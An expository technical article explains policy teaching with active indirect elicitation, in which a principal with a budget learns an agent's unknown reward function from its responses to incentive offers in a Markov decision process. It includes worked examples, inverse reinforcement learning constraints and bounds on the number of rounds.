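# Teaching a desired policy to an agent whose reward function the principal does not know

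## The problem, its terms and its assumptions

In policy teaching, a principal wants an agent to behave in a chosen way and can add to the agent's rewards, but cannot give orders. For example, parents may want their child to come straight home from school. They can offer television time or money for a snack, but the child chooses the route, and the parents do not know how much the child enjoys the park on the way. Similarly, the owners of a question-and-answer website can give points and badges to visitors who answer open questions, but do not know how much each visitor values an hour of their time.

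In 2008 Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes, computer scientists at Harvard, proposed a method for this problem called active indirect elicitation. The principal guesses what the agent values, makes an offer that would produce the desired behaviour if the guess were right, and observes what the agent does. If the agent does something else, the guess was wrong, and the response usually rules out many other guesses too. Elicitation means finding out someone's preferences. The method is indirect because the principal infers those preferences from behaviour, and active because the principal keeps changing the offer to learn from the agent's new behaviour.

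### States, policies and values

The method works inside a Markov decision process, the standard model of a person or machine that makes one decision after another, where each decision affects what comes next. The model has five parts:

- a set of states S, such as the places where the child can be;
- a set of actions A, such as the directions in which the child can walk;
- a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
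- a reward function R, where R(s) is how much the agent likes being in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.

A policy π is a rule that names one action, π(s), for every state. Its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π for ever:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′), summed over all next states s′.

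The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a now and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q.

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) simulates a child's walk home from school on a grid of sixteen squares, with one school, one park, one home and road everywhere else. Four places (school, park, road and home) are enough to show the arithmetic. From the school the child can step into the park or onto the road. From the road the child can go home or turn back to the park, and from the park the child can take the road or stay. The walk ends at home. Let the discount factor γ be 0.7, and let the child's rewards be 0 at school, 1 for each step spent in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1.5 on reaching home. Staying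 in the park forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33, to a child who is already there, and 2.33 to a child still at school. Going straight home is worth only 0.39 from the school, so the child goes to the park and stays there.

### What the principal may offer

An incentive, or offer, is a function Δ that adds an amount Δ(s) to the agent's reward in each state. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, a workshop paper from the same summer, call an offer admissible if it meets two conditions. It never punishes, so Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state. And it stays within a budget Dmax:

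V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax, where V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s, π_T(s), s′) V_Δ(s′).

Here π_T is the target policy, the one the principal wants. V_Δ has the same form as the agent's value function, with payments in place of rewards, so V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted total the principal pays an agent that follows the target policy from the start state. Assuming a single start state loses no generality, because it can be a dummy state that leads at random to the real ones. The conference paper on value-based teaching also caps the payment in any one state at Δmax.

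The budget limits only what the principal pays when the agent follows the target policy. If the agent collects payments while following a different policy, the principal may pay more than Dmax, because the definition sets no limit in that case.

In the four-place walk, the parents can make "straight home" the child's best policy by adding slightly more than 3.98 to the reward for reaching home. The child gets there two steps after leaving school, so the discounted cost is 0.49 × 3.98, or about 1.95. Suppose a second child differs only in valuing each step in the park at 1.2 instead of 1. Without an offer, the two children behave identically, but the second will walk straight home only if the parents add more than 4.93, at a discounted cost of about 2.42. Parents with a budget of 2 can therefore teach the first child but not the second, and they can't find out which child they have by watching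 the usual walk. They can find out by offering 4 at home, because the first child will then walk home and the second will still head for the park.

The principal knows S, A, P and γ and sees the agent's policy, but does not know R. It must find an admissible offer under which the agent follows the target policy and strictly prefers it to every other policy, or establish that no such offer exists. When R is unknown, Zhang and Parkes accept any such offer, not only the cheapest.

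### The easier case of a known reward

If the principal did know R, it could compute the cheapest offer directly. For a fixed policy, the agent's values are a linear function of the rewards, and the principal's spending is a linear function of the payments. So the whole task fits into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

minimise V_Δ(start), subject to

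Q(s, π_T(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a, and Δ admissible.

Here Q is the agent's action value under the target policy when its reward is R + Δ, and the small positive number ε is the strictness margin. Without this margin, the agent could be indifferent between the target policy and another policy and might choose that one. If the program has no solution, no admissible offer can induce the target policy with that margin. The loop for unknown rewards reuses this step with the principal's current guess in place of R.

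Some target policies cannot be induced, however much the principal pays. Zhang and Parkes give the example of two states, with actions "stay" and "move", and a target policy of staying in both. The agent strictly prefers to stay in a state only if it values that state more than the other, which cannot be true of both states. The problem disappears if the principal can pay for an action in a state instead of for the state alone.

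*Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) extends the program to many agents who all face the same offer, such as the visitors to one website. The principal still knows their rewards. For a given state and action, the agents' constraints differ only by a constant, so the principal can keep only the strictest one. The program therefore stays the same size however many agents there are.

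### Why the principal cannot simply pay the maximum

Paying the agent equally in every state does not change its policy, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount. A principal that does not know R would therefore spend its budget without effect if it skipped the learning and offered as much as it could everywhere.

The payments have to differ between states, and the right differences depend on R. Zhang and Parkes use a sequence of take-it-or-leave-it decisions in one of their proofs, and a version with two chores and no discounting shows why. Suppose parents have a budget of 10, and their child can do or skip each chore. If the child's dislike of the dishes is 7 and of the laundry is 2, offering 7.5 for the dishes and 2.5 for the laundry gets both done. A child with the opposite tastes would do the dishes, for which the parents would overpay, but skip the laundry, because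 2.5 is less than that child's dislike of 7. Offering 5 for each chore would get only one done by either child. Offering 7.5 for each would get both done by either child, but would cost 15, which exceeds the budget.

The size of the agent's reward matters as much as its pattern. Zhang and Parkes point out that a five-dollar discount will not sell a car, even if the seller has worked out which car the buyer likes best.

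### The seven assumptions

The workshop paper lists seven assumptions, and each supports a particular step of the method.

1. The sets of states and actions are finite. A reward function is then a list of |S| numbers, and finitely many inequalities settle whether a policy is optimal for it.
2. No reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value. The candidate reward functions then fill a bounded region, which the principal can whittle down.
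3. The agent can work out its optimal policy. This ties behaviour to reward: if a candidate reward function would make some other policy optimal, the agent's behaviour contradicts it.
4. The principal observes the agent's policy, meaning its action in every state. Each response then yields a full set of inequalities. With only samples of the agent's actions, the principal has to approximate.
5. Incentives add to rewards, so that an agent offered Δ plans with R + Δ. The principal knows Δ, and can therefore turn a response to the offer into a statement about R alone.
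6. The agent's reward function does not change. Responses from different rounds then all concern the same unknown, and the principal can combine them.
7. The agent is myopic: it responds to the present offer and ignores how its response will shape later offers. The principal can then take behaviour at face value, which it could not do with an agent that held out for better terms.

Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of optimal planning, a constant reward and myopia are hard to satisfy, but expect mild violations to cause no major trouble. This is a remark without a proof, and there is some reason to doubt it. The basic method permanently discards any reward function that a single response contradicts, so one mistake by the agent could eliminate the true reward. However, they interpret the planning assumption fairly loosely. The agent need not understand its own preferences or calculate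 anything, as long as it settles over time into the behaviour that serves it best.

Myopia is a more plausible assumption for some agents than for others. In his doctoral thesis, *Computational Environment Design*, Zhang (2012) defends it for large websites, where most people use a service without thinking about how it might change and one person's actions hardly affect the next redesign. It is much harder to defend for a child bargaining with two parents.

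Besides the seven assumptions, the problem statement also assumes that the principal knows γ, which measures the agent's patience. A human agent's γ is arguably as private as their reward function, and a principal with the wrong γ would infer the wrong inequalities from what it observes.

### Why watch instead of ask

Zhang and Parkes object to asking the agent directly what it wants, partly because the questions would be too hard to answer. They acknowledge that direct questions have worked in auctions for bundles of goods and in user interface design, but an agent's states depend on one another, so it is difficult to value any one of them accurately. Comparing whole policies is no easier, since a problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 5^20 policies, about 95 trillion, and the agent has probably considered only a few of them.

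Zhang and Parkes also object that questions are intrusive. They argue in the conference paper that a principal that cannot impose actions has little reason to expect that it can impose a long questionnaire. Zhang adds that questions about preferences may disrupt what a website's users are doing and make them suspicious of the owner's motives. Behaviour can also be more informative, because an answer to a direct question typically gives one constraint on the agent's preferences, whereas an observed policy gives one for every state and alternative action.

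None of these papers compares the two approaches experimentally, so the case for watching the agent rests on argument. That case also assumes that the agent is myopic, because an agent that would distort its answers to get a better deal could distort its behaviour for the same reason.

### Where the idea came from

Economists have inferred preferences from choices since Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Varian (2006), in *Revealed Preference*, surveys the work that followed, emphasising its empirical uses. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought a similar idea to Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They showed that an observed policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They found that this set of reward functions is usually large, and suggested rules of thumb for choosing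 one.

For some uses of inverse reinforcement learning, any sensible reward function that fits the observed behaviour will do. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the technique in 2004 to train a machine to imitate an expert. They could give the machine any reward function they liked, so they only needed one that produced the right behaviour. A principal in policy teaching has to work with the reward function the agent already has. Earlier methods also drew conclusions from behaviour in one fixed environment, whereas Zhang and Parkes changed the environment to get behaviour that would distinguish between the remaining candidate reward functions.

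Earlier principal-agent theory in economics concentrated on problems where the principal typically knows the agent's preferences but cannot see its actions. In policy teaching, the principal sees the agent's actions and does not know its preferences at first, but can learn them through repeated interaction.

Zhang's earlier thesis, *Policy teaching* (2007), was on the same subject. The 2008 conference paper deals with a principal that wants the best policy it can afford, and the 2008 workshop paper with a principal that has one fixed policy in mind. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) developed the fixed-policy version further and extended it to partial observations and strategic agents. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by the same researchers, then generalised the approach beyond payments, letting the principal change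 other features of the agent's surroundings, such as the layout of a website.

Later researchers kept the setting but changed the goal. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) describes this line of work as the closest to its own, but minimises the principal's total expected cost instead of inducing a particular action within a budget. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) returns to the budgeted problem and includes an example in which the principal's utility jumps as the budget allocation changes. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the principal still does not know the agent's reward function and must also learn its own from the rewards it receives.

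## The elicitation loop step by step

When the agent responds to an offer, the principal learns which policy is optimal for the agent's own reward R plus the payments. To learn about R, the principal has to turn this into conditions on R. Ng and Russell derived these conditions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and the elicitation loop applies their result once per round.

### From an observed policy to inequalities

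Write the reward function as a column R of |S| numbers, and the values of a policy π as a column V. Let Pπ be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of moving from s to each state when the agent takes action π(s). The definition of the value function then becomes one equation for all states at once:

V = R + γPπV.

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γPπ)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

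V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γPπ + γ²Pπ² + …, so its (s, s′) entry is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The value of a policy is thus a weighted sum of rewards whose weights do not depend on R.

The policy π is optimal when Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Both sides of this inequality contain R(s), because the reward depends on the state and not on the action, and both multiply the expected next value by γ. After cancelling these, as Oh does in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one has

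PπV ≥ PaV for every action a,

where Pa is the transition matrix of an agent that takes action a everywhere, and the inequality holds row by row. Substituting the formula for V gives the inverse-reinforcement-learning (IRL) constraints:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The principal knows everything to the left of R, so each row is a linear inequality in the |S| unknown rewards. There is one row for every state and alternative action.

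In the four-place walk home from school, with γ = 0.7, the child goes to the park, stays there, and would turn back to the park if put on the road. The constraints for this policy reduce to two:

- R(park) ≥ R(road), or the child would not stay in the park;
- R(park) ≥ 0.3 R(home), or the child would go home from the road.

The second inequality comes from comparing R(home) with R(park)/(1 − 0.7), the value of staying in the park for good. The reward at school drops out because the child never returns there. Both inequalities hold for a child who values each step in the park at 1, for one who values it at 1.2, and for one whose reward is zero everywhere.

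### What a response to an offer adds

An agent that receives the offer Δ̂ plans with R + Δ̂. If it responds with policy π′, the same theorem applies to the sum:

(Pπ′ − Pa)(I − γPπ′)⁻¹(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0 for every action a.

The principal chose Δ̂, so the part that contains it is a column of known numbers, and R is still the only unknown. Without an offer, that column is zero and doubling every reward still satisfies the constraints, so the principal can't learn from them how large the agent's rewards are. An offer adds known amounts against which the principal can measure those rewards.

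Suppose the parents offer 4 for reaching home, and the child values each step in the park at 1.2. This child still goes to the park and stays there, but would now go home if put on the road. The constraints become

R(park) ≥ 0.3 R(road) + 0.21 R(home) + 0.84 and R(park) ≤ 0.3 R(home) + 1.2.

If the parents knew that the child's reward is −0.5 on the road and 1.5 at home, they could now infer that the child's reward at the park is between about 1.01 and 1.65. From the usual walk alone, they could have inferred only that it was at least 0.45.

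Each reward function is a point in a space with |S| dimensions, and each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary. The candidates that remain after a response therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. After any number of rounds, the principal can still use a linear program to find a point in the set or establish that it is empty.

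Zhang and Parkes note that this step also works when the principal changes something other than payments, such as which states an action leads to. The principal then writes the constraints with the altered transition probabilities, and R is still the only unknown. However, finding an alteration that would produce the target policy may take much more computation than finding payments, because payments just add to the reward.

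### Which reward functions stay in play

Recent work calls the set of all reward functions that explain an observed behaviour the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) is about transferring an expert's behaviour to new environments. The size of the feasible set is an obstacle there, because its members can lead to different policies once the environment changes. In policy teaching, these differences help the principal. If two candidate reward functions lead to different responses to an offer, the agent's response to that offer will rule out at least one of them.

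The consistent set in policy teaching is usually smaller than the feasible set. The principal only wants to know the reward in order to induce the target policy, so it also drops every reward function for which no admissible offer would do that. A reward function R is in the consistent set if it fits every response so far and there is some Δ such that

- R + Δ makes the target policy better than every alternative by the strictness margin ε, and
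- Δ is admissible.

This set is convex too. If one offer works for R₁ and another works for R₂, the average of the two offers works for the average of R₁ and R₂, because all the conditions are linear.

### The loop

The algorithm in the workshop paper by Zhang and Parkes runs as follows.

1. Observe the agent's policy without any offer, and write down its IRL constraints. Add the limit Rmax on the size of each reward, and the two conditions on Δ above.
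2. Find a reward function R̂ and an offer Δ̂ that together satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, stop and report failure.
3. Offer Δ̂ and observe the agent's new policy π′.
4. If π′ is the target policy, stop and keep the offer.
5. Otherwise, add the IRL constraints that π′ places on R + Δ̂, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 needs only one linear program, which solves for R and Δ together. The algorithm does not specify which of the many solutions to pick. The choice affects how many rounds the loop takes, but not whether it ends with a correct answer.

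Each round makes progress whether or not the guess R̂ is right. If R̂ is right, the target policy is the only optimal policy under the offer, so the agent must follow it. If the agent does anything else, R̂ is wrong, and the new constraints exclude it. They can't exclude the agent's actual reward function, because the agent chose an optimal policy for that reward plus the offer. Zhang describes each round as a hypothesis and an experiment, where the experiment either produces the behaviour the principal wants or rejects the hypothesis.

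A wrong guess can also succeed, since the same offer may work for many reward functions. The principal has no reason to mind.

If step 2 fails because the consistent set is empty, no admissible offer can induce the target policy with margin ε. If such an offer existed, the agent's actual reward function would be in the set and would stay there. This proof depends on the principal's assumptions. If Rmax is too low, the actual reward function may lie outside the set from the start, and the set can then become empty even though a suitable offer exists.

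### Why the target policy must win by a margin

The target policy must be better than the alternatives under R̂ + Δ̂, not just optimal. If optimality were enough, the principal could guess that the agent is indifferent to everything, with R̂ = 0 in every state, and offer nothing. This guess would pass all the tests in step 2, because every policy is optimal for an indifferent agent. The actual agent would carry on as before, and its behaviour would not contradict the guess, because its old policy would also count as optimal. The principal could then repeat the same guess and the same empty offer forever.

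The margin ε rules out ties by requiring R̂ + Δ̂ to make the target policy the unique optimum, so any other response refutes the guess. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent chooses by a fixed rule unknown to the principal, and they plan for the choice the principal would like least.

The IRL constraints also show why no payments for states can induce the policy of staying put in both of two states. Under this policy Pπ is the identity matrix, so V = R/(1 − γ), and the alternative action swaps the states. The margin therefore requires both

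(R₁ − R₂)/(1 − γ) ≥ ε and (R₂ − R₁)/(1 − γ) ≥ ε.

Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is false. Without the margin, the only solutions have R₁ = R₂, which makes the agent indifferent. The loop would report failure here before making any offers.

If the principal pays for actions, the target policy can meet the margin. In either state, an agent whose only reward is 1 each time it stays earns exactly 1 more by always staying than by moving once and then staying. Zhang and Parkes note that for any policy, some reward function of this kind strictly induces it, and that their results carry over to this setting.

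The sources measure ε slightly inconsistently. Zhang defines it as a gap between action values, Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε, but his matrix inequality requires (Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ ε, which omits the factor γ. The inequality therefore guarantees an action-value gap of only γε. A principal who wants the full margin needs ε/γ on the right-hand side. The loop works the same way with either bound.

A larger ε gives the target policy a safer margin over other policies, but the principal then gives up on some agents it could have taught with a smaller margin.

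The workshop paper's problem statement requires the agent to strictly prefer the target policy under the final offer. The loop checks slightly less than this, because the principal stops as soon as it sees the target policy, which an exactly indifferent agent might also follow. The margin doesn't rule this out, since it holds for the guess R̂, which may be wrong. In his thesis, Zhang sets the more modest goal of finding an admissible offer and observing the target policy.

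### A worked example with two forks

Each episode begins in a start state, from which the agent moves to fork A or fork B with probability 1/2 each. At either fork it chooses between two states, a favourite and a target, and then the episode ends. The principal wants it to choose the target state at both forks.

Let gA be how much more the agent values its favourite at fork A than the target there, and let gB be the same gap at fork B. The principal knows neither gap, but it can add an incentive dA to the target state at A and dB to the target state at B. The agent complies at A if dA is greater than gA, refuses if dA is smaller, and could do either if they are equal. The same holds at B. A full reward function has more than two numbers, but only these two gaps affect the agent's choices, so the principal can plot each candidate reward function as a point (gA, gB) on a plane.

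Let γ = 0.9 and let the budget Dmax be 4.05. The agent reaches a target state two steps after the start, which discounts a payment there by 0.9² = 0.81, and it reaches each fork half the time. The expected discounted cost of the target policy is therefore 0.405(dA + dB). Keeping this within 4.05 means that

dA + dB ≤ 10.

Without an offer, the agent chooses its favourite at both forks, so gA ≥ 0 and gB ≥ 0. Each payment must exceed the corresponding gap to induce the target policy, which the budget allows only if gA + gB is below 10. If each payment must exceed its gap by a margin of 0.01, the gaps can add up to at most 9.98. The figures below ignore this margin and assume that Rmax is large enough not to matter.

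The candidates then form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and an area of 50. Suppose the principal always guesses the centroid, the triangle's centre of mass, which is at (3.33, 3.33). If this guess is right, payments just above 3.33 at each fork are enough. They add up to 6.67, which leaves 3.33 of the allowed 10 unspent. The principal splits this equally between the forks and offers (5, 5).

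Suppose the agent's actual gaps are (6, 2). It refuses at A, because 5 is less than 6, and complies at B. The principal concludes that gA ≥ 5 and gB ≤ 5. Together with the budget, this leaves a triangle with corners at (5, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 5). Its area is 12.5, so one response has ruled out three quarters of the candidates.

The centroid of the new triangle is (6.67, 1.67). Covering these gaps takes 8.33, and sharing the remaining 1.67 equally gives the offer (7.5, 2.5). Since 7.5 is more than 6 and 2.5 is more than 2, the agent chooses the target state at both forks, and the loop stops.

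If the gaps are (7, 6) instead, the agent refuses the first offer at both forks. The principal now knows that each gap is at least 5, so payments that exceed both gaps must total more than 10. The consistent set is therefore empty, and the principal has proved the task impossible with a single offer, without needing to learn the exact gaps or how far their total exceeds the budget.

The same rule for guessing and sharing leads to different histories for other agents:

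| Actual gaps (gA, gB) | Response to (5, 5) | Response to (7.5, 2.5) | Response to (8.75, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Complies at both; loop stops | – | – |
| (6, 2) | Refuses at A | Complies at both; loop stops | – |
| (8, 1) | Refuses at A | Refuses at A | Complies at both; loop stops |
| (9, 4) | Refuses at A | Refuses at both; impossible | – |
| (7, 6) | Refuses at both; impossible | – | – |

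The agent with gaps (8, 1) needs a third offer because it refuses only at A in response to both of the first two. The second response leaves a triangle with an area of 3.125, a quarter of the previous triangle's area. The agents with gaps (9, 4) and (7, 6) exceed the budget by the same amount, since both pairs add up to 13. But the first response of the agent with gaps (9, 4) matches that of an agent the principal can teach, and only the second offer distinguishes them.

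### Stopping without knowing the reward

When the loop stops for the agent with gaps (6, 2), the principal's last guess is (6.67, 1.67), which is wrong. The principal knows only that gA is between 5 and 7.5 and gB is between 0 and 2.5. Every point in this square, which has an area of 6.25, is consistent with all the responses. The principal doesn't need to narrow the ranges further because the offer (7.5, 2.5) works for essentially the whole square.

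Stopping early saves rounds but can cost money later. The principal pays 4.05 per episode, but if it knew the gaps, it could induce the same behaviour for just over 0.405 × 8 = 3.24. Given what it knows, it can't safely pay less, because the gaps might lie near the corner of the square at (7.5, 2.5), where a lower offer would fail. A principal that expects to pay for many episodes might therefore want to keep experimenting after the loop stops. Zhang concentrates on quickly finding an offer that works and treats its cost as secondary.

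Other work uses payments only to learn about the agent. *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal that has no target policy and wants to know which of several known types of agent it faces. The principal chooses payments that make the types behave differently. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid with five types and an imperfect sensor, it identified the type correctly about 29% of the time on average without payments and 57% with them. In Zhang and Parkes's loop, by contrast, the principal would spend nothing on telling two types apart if one offer worked for both.

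### What a failed round can cost

The budget limits the cost only under the target policy, so a failed round may cost less or more than Dmax. It costs less in the two-fork example, where all the payments are in target states and the agent cannot reach those states more often than the target policy does. When the agent with gaps (6, 2) refuses at A, the principal pays only at B, at an expected discounted cost of 0.405 × 5, or about 2.03.

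The walk home from school shows how a failed round can exceed the budget. Suppose the parents have a budget of 2 and guess that the child's rewards are 0.5 for each step in the park, −2 on the road and 1.5 at home. This guess fits the child's usual behaviour. The parents make an admissible offer of 2 for each step on the road, to make up for how unpleasant they think it is, and 1.2 for reaching home. If the guess is right, the child will walk straight home, at a discounted cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.49 × 1.2, or about 1.99.

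But suppose the child's actual rewards are 1 in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1.5 at home. With the payment, a step on the road is worth 1.5 to this child, more than a step in the park. The child's best policy is to walk from school to the road and then alternate between the park and the road, never going home. The parents pay 2 at every other step, and the discounted total is 1.4/(1 − 0.49), or about 2.75, which is more than a third over their budget.

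The overspending could be worse. Under the workshop paper's definition, the budget doesn't limit payments in states that the target policy never reaches from the start, so the principal can make those payments as large as it likes. The cap Δmax in the conference paper by Zhang and Parkes limits the discounted cost of any round to Δmax/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. With a cap of 2 and γ = 0.7, that limit is about 6.67, more than three times the parents' budget of 2.

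The more general formulation by Zhang and colleagues lets the set of admissible changes depend on how the agent would respond. But the principal predicts those responses from its guess of the agent's reward function. In a failed round that guess is wrong, so the agent still does something that the principal did not check against the budget.

Whether this matters depends on how long a round lasts. A website that tests each offer for a day can probably afford a few expensive days. If the principal must wait months for the agent to settle into a new policy, or can make only a few offers before its money runs out, the cost of failed rounds may matter more than their number. *Incentive Decision Processes* includes this cost in its objective. In its example, a landlord who pays for heating offers a tenant money to choose a different temperature. If the tenant refuses, the landlord pays no incentive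 but still pays the usual heating bill, and the method weighs that loss against what the refusal reveals about the tenant.

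## How many rounds the loop needs

When an offer fails, the principal can discard its guess R̂ and every reward function close to R̂, because the same offer would have worked for those too. The candidates lie in a bounded region, so only a finite number of guesses can fail. That number may be very large if the principal guesses carelessly, but it grows only in proportion to the number of states if the principal always guesses the centroid (centre of mass) of the consistent set.

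### What a failed offer rules out

Suppose that under R̂ + Δ̂ the target action beats every other action by at least ε in each state, and that the agent's actual reward differs from R̂ by at most η in any state. The offer Δ̂ still works if η is small enough:

1. The value of each state under the target policy changes by at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which is η/(1 − γ).
2. The gap between the target action and another action a is Q(s, π_T(s)) − Q(s, a) = γ Σ [P(s, π_T(s), s′) − P(s, a, s′)] V(s′), because R(s) cancels. At worst, the average value after the target action falls by η/(1 − γ) and the average after a rises by the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2γη/(1 − γ).
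3. The gap stays positive as long as 2γη/(1 − γ) < ε, or η < ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

The reward functions within this distance of R̂ form a cube with one dimension for each state and sides just under

δ = ε(1 − γ)/γ.

For every reward function in the cube, the target policy would be the agent's only optimal response to Δ̂. So if the agent follows any other policy, the new constraints exclude the whole cube.

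Step 2 can't be tightened in general. If two actions lead to two different states that the agent never leaves, lowering one state's reward by η and raising the other's by η changes the gap by exactly 2γη/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.7 and a gap between action values of ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.0043. The weaker margin in Zhang's matrix inequality would give a smaller cube, with sides of ε(1 − γ), or 0.003. The cube shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, because errors about distant rewards matter more. At γ = 0.95, δ is about 0.0005.

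We can bound the number of failed guesses by dividing the box of possible rewards, which runs from −Rmax to Rmax in each state, into cells with sides just under δ/2. Any two reward functions in the same cell are so close that if one fails as a guess, the other is ruled out. Each cell therefore contains at most one failed guess, so the number of failures is at most the number of cells, which is about (4Rmax/δ)^|S|. Zhang and Parkes omit the proof from their workshop paper for lack of space, but they count cubes with sides of exactly δ/2.

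This bound holds no matter how the principal chooses its guesses, but it grows exponentially with the number of states. It is about 10^57 for a problem with Rmax = 4 and 16 states, such as the grid in the simulated walk home.

A poor rule for choosing guesses can be slow even in a small problem. In the example with two forks, suppose the principal always guesses the smallest gaps it has not ruled out and pays 0.01 more than each. An agent with gaps of 6 and 2 would turn down about 600 offers before one worked, while the principal that guessed the centroid needed only two offers.

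### Guessing the centroid

Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that if a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) contains the centroid of a convex set, it contains at least 1/e (about 37%) of the set's volume, in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the minimum is 4/9. Cutting a triangle through its centroid, parallel to one side, leaves exactly 4/9 of its area in the smaller piece.

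When the centroid R̂ fails as a guess, the remaining candidates form a convex set that does not contain R̂, so they all lie on one side of some flat boundary through R̂. Each failure therefore rules out everything on the other side, leaving at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume. A failure often rules out more than this bound guarantees. In the two-fork example, the first failed offer left only a quarter of the candidates because the principal had offered more than its guess required.

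Suppose for now that the loop must end before the volume of the consistent set falls below δ^|S|, the volume of a single cube. Starting from a volume of Rmax^|S|, the number of rounds is then at most

|S| log_b(Rmax/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

The number of states has moved from the exponent to a factor in front.

For 16 states, γ = 0.7, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 4, this gives about 239 rounds, or 240 with the extra round that Zhang allows. This calculation uses a box with sides of Rmax, but rewards between −Rmax and Rmax fill a box with sides of 2Rmax, which raises the bound to about 264. The workshop paper's own formula gives nearly the same figure, 263, because it halves the widths of both the box and the cube.

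The bound changes little with the margin or the agent's patience. A margin ten times smaller adds about 80 rounds to the original 264, and raising γ to 0.95 instead adds about 73. The number of states has a larger effect, and with 100 states the bound is about 1,640 rounds.

For a website that tests one offer a day, 264 rounds would take almost nine months. The loop will probably finish much sooner, because 264 is a worst case and the proof uses little of what the principal learns. Each response adds many constraints, but, as Zhang notes, the proof guarantees only that one of them removes a constant fraction of the volume. In Zhang and Parkes's simulations, which used a simpler choice rule, the loop took about ten rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states.

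### A gap in the first proof

The workshop paper does not justify the assumption that the loop ends before the volume falls below that of one cube. A failed offer removes a cube around the guess, but the principal also needs a cube of candidates to remain around the agent's actual reward. The IRL constraints never exclude the actual reward, but they can pass arbitrarily close to it and exclude most of the candidates near it.

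The consistent set could then become very thin while staying long. In the two-fork example, a square with sides of 0.01 has an area of 0.0001. A strip 1 unit long and 0.00005 wide has half that area, but a principal left with this strip could still be wrong about one of the gaps by almost 1. The count of cells still proves that the loop ends eventually, but the volume argument no longer shows that it ends within |S| log_b(Rmax/δ) rounds.

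In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues repair the argument by making the principal discard less. After each failure, it does the following:

1. It finds a hyperplane (a flat boundary) between the cube around R̂ and the reward functions that fit the agent's response. One must exist, because the two sets are convex and do not overlap. In policy teaching, the principal can find it with a linear program.
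2. It slides the hyperplane towards R̂, without tilting it, until it almost reaches R̂.
3. It keeps every candidate on the side away from R̂, and uses this single inequality in place of the IRL constraints from that response.

To see why this protects the actual reward R*, write the original hyperplane as w·R = c, with the cube around R̂ on the side where w·R ≤ c. Within that cube, the largest value of w·R is w·R̂ + h, where h is δ/2 times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Therefore w·R̂ + h ≤ c. The actual reward is on the other side, so w·R* ≥ c, and it follows that

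w·R* − h ≥ w·R̂.

The left-hand side is the smallest value of w·R in a cube of the same size around R*, so that whole cube lies on the side the principal keeps. The discarded side still contains the centroid, so the principal removes at least 1/e of the volume.

The cube around R* must also lie in the initial consistent set. Zhang's thesis assumes that the agent's reward is at least δ inside the limit Rmax in every state, which keeps the cube inside the box. But every member of the consistent set must also have an admissible offer that induces the target policy with margin ε. If overcoming the agent's actual reward takes the whole budget, overcoming some nearby rewards will take more, so those rewards will not be in the set.

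The general theorem by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem with a weaker guarantee. For policy teaching, it requires an admissible offer that works for the actual reward with a margin of 2ε. The same offer then works with a margin of at least ε for every reward function in the surrounding cube. If the principal reaches the round limit without success, it can therefore conclude only that no admissible offer achieves a margin of 2ε, whereas the original loop rules out a margin of ε. The thesis omits the 2ε condition from its version for policy teaching, although the proof appears to need it.

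The repaired loop may also take more rounds in practice. The principal keeps some reward functions that earlier responses contradict, so its next guess, the centroid, may be one that those responses already rule out.

### The cost of finding the centroid

Computing the centroid exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The principal can instead estimate the centroid by averaging random points from the set. Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala showed in 2004 that O(|S|) points are enough to ensure, with probability as close to 1 as desired, that any half-space containing the average contains at least a constant fraction of the set's volume.

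The principal draws the points with a random walk inside the consistent set. Drawing all the points takes O(|S|⁴) steps of O(|S|²) operations each, so each round takes O(|S|⁶) operations. Doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about 64. Zhang and Parkes doubted that the method would scale to large state spaces, and proposed a simpler rule that needs only a linear program.

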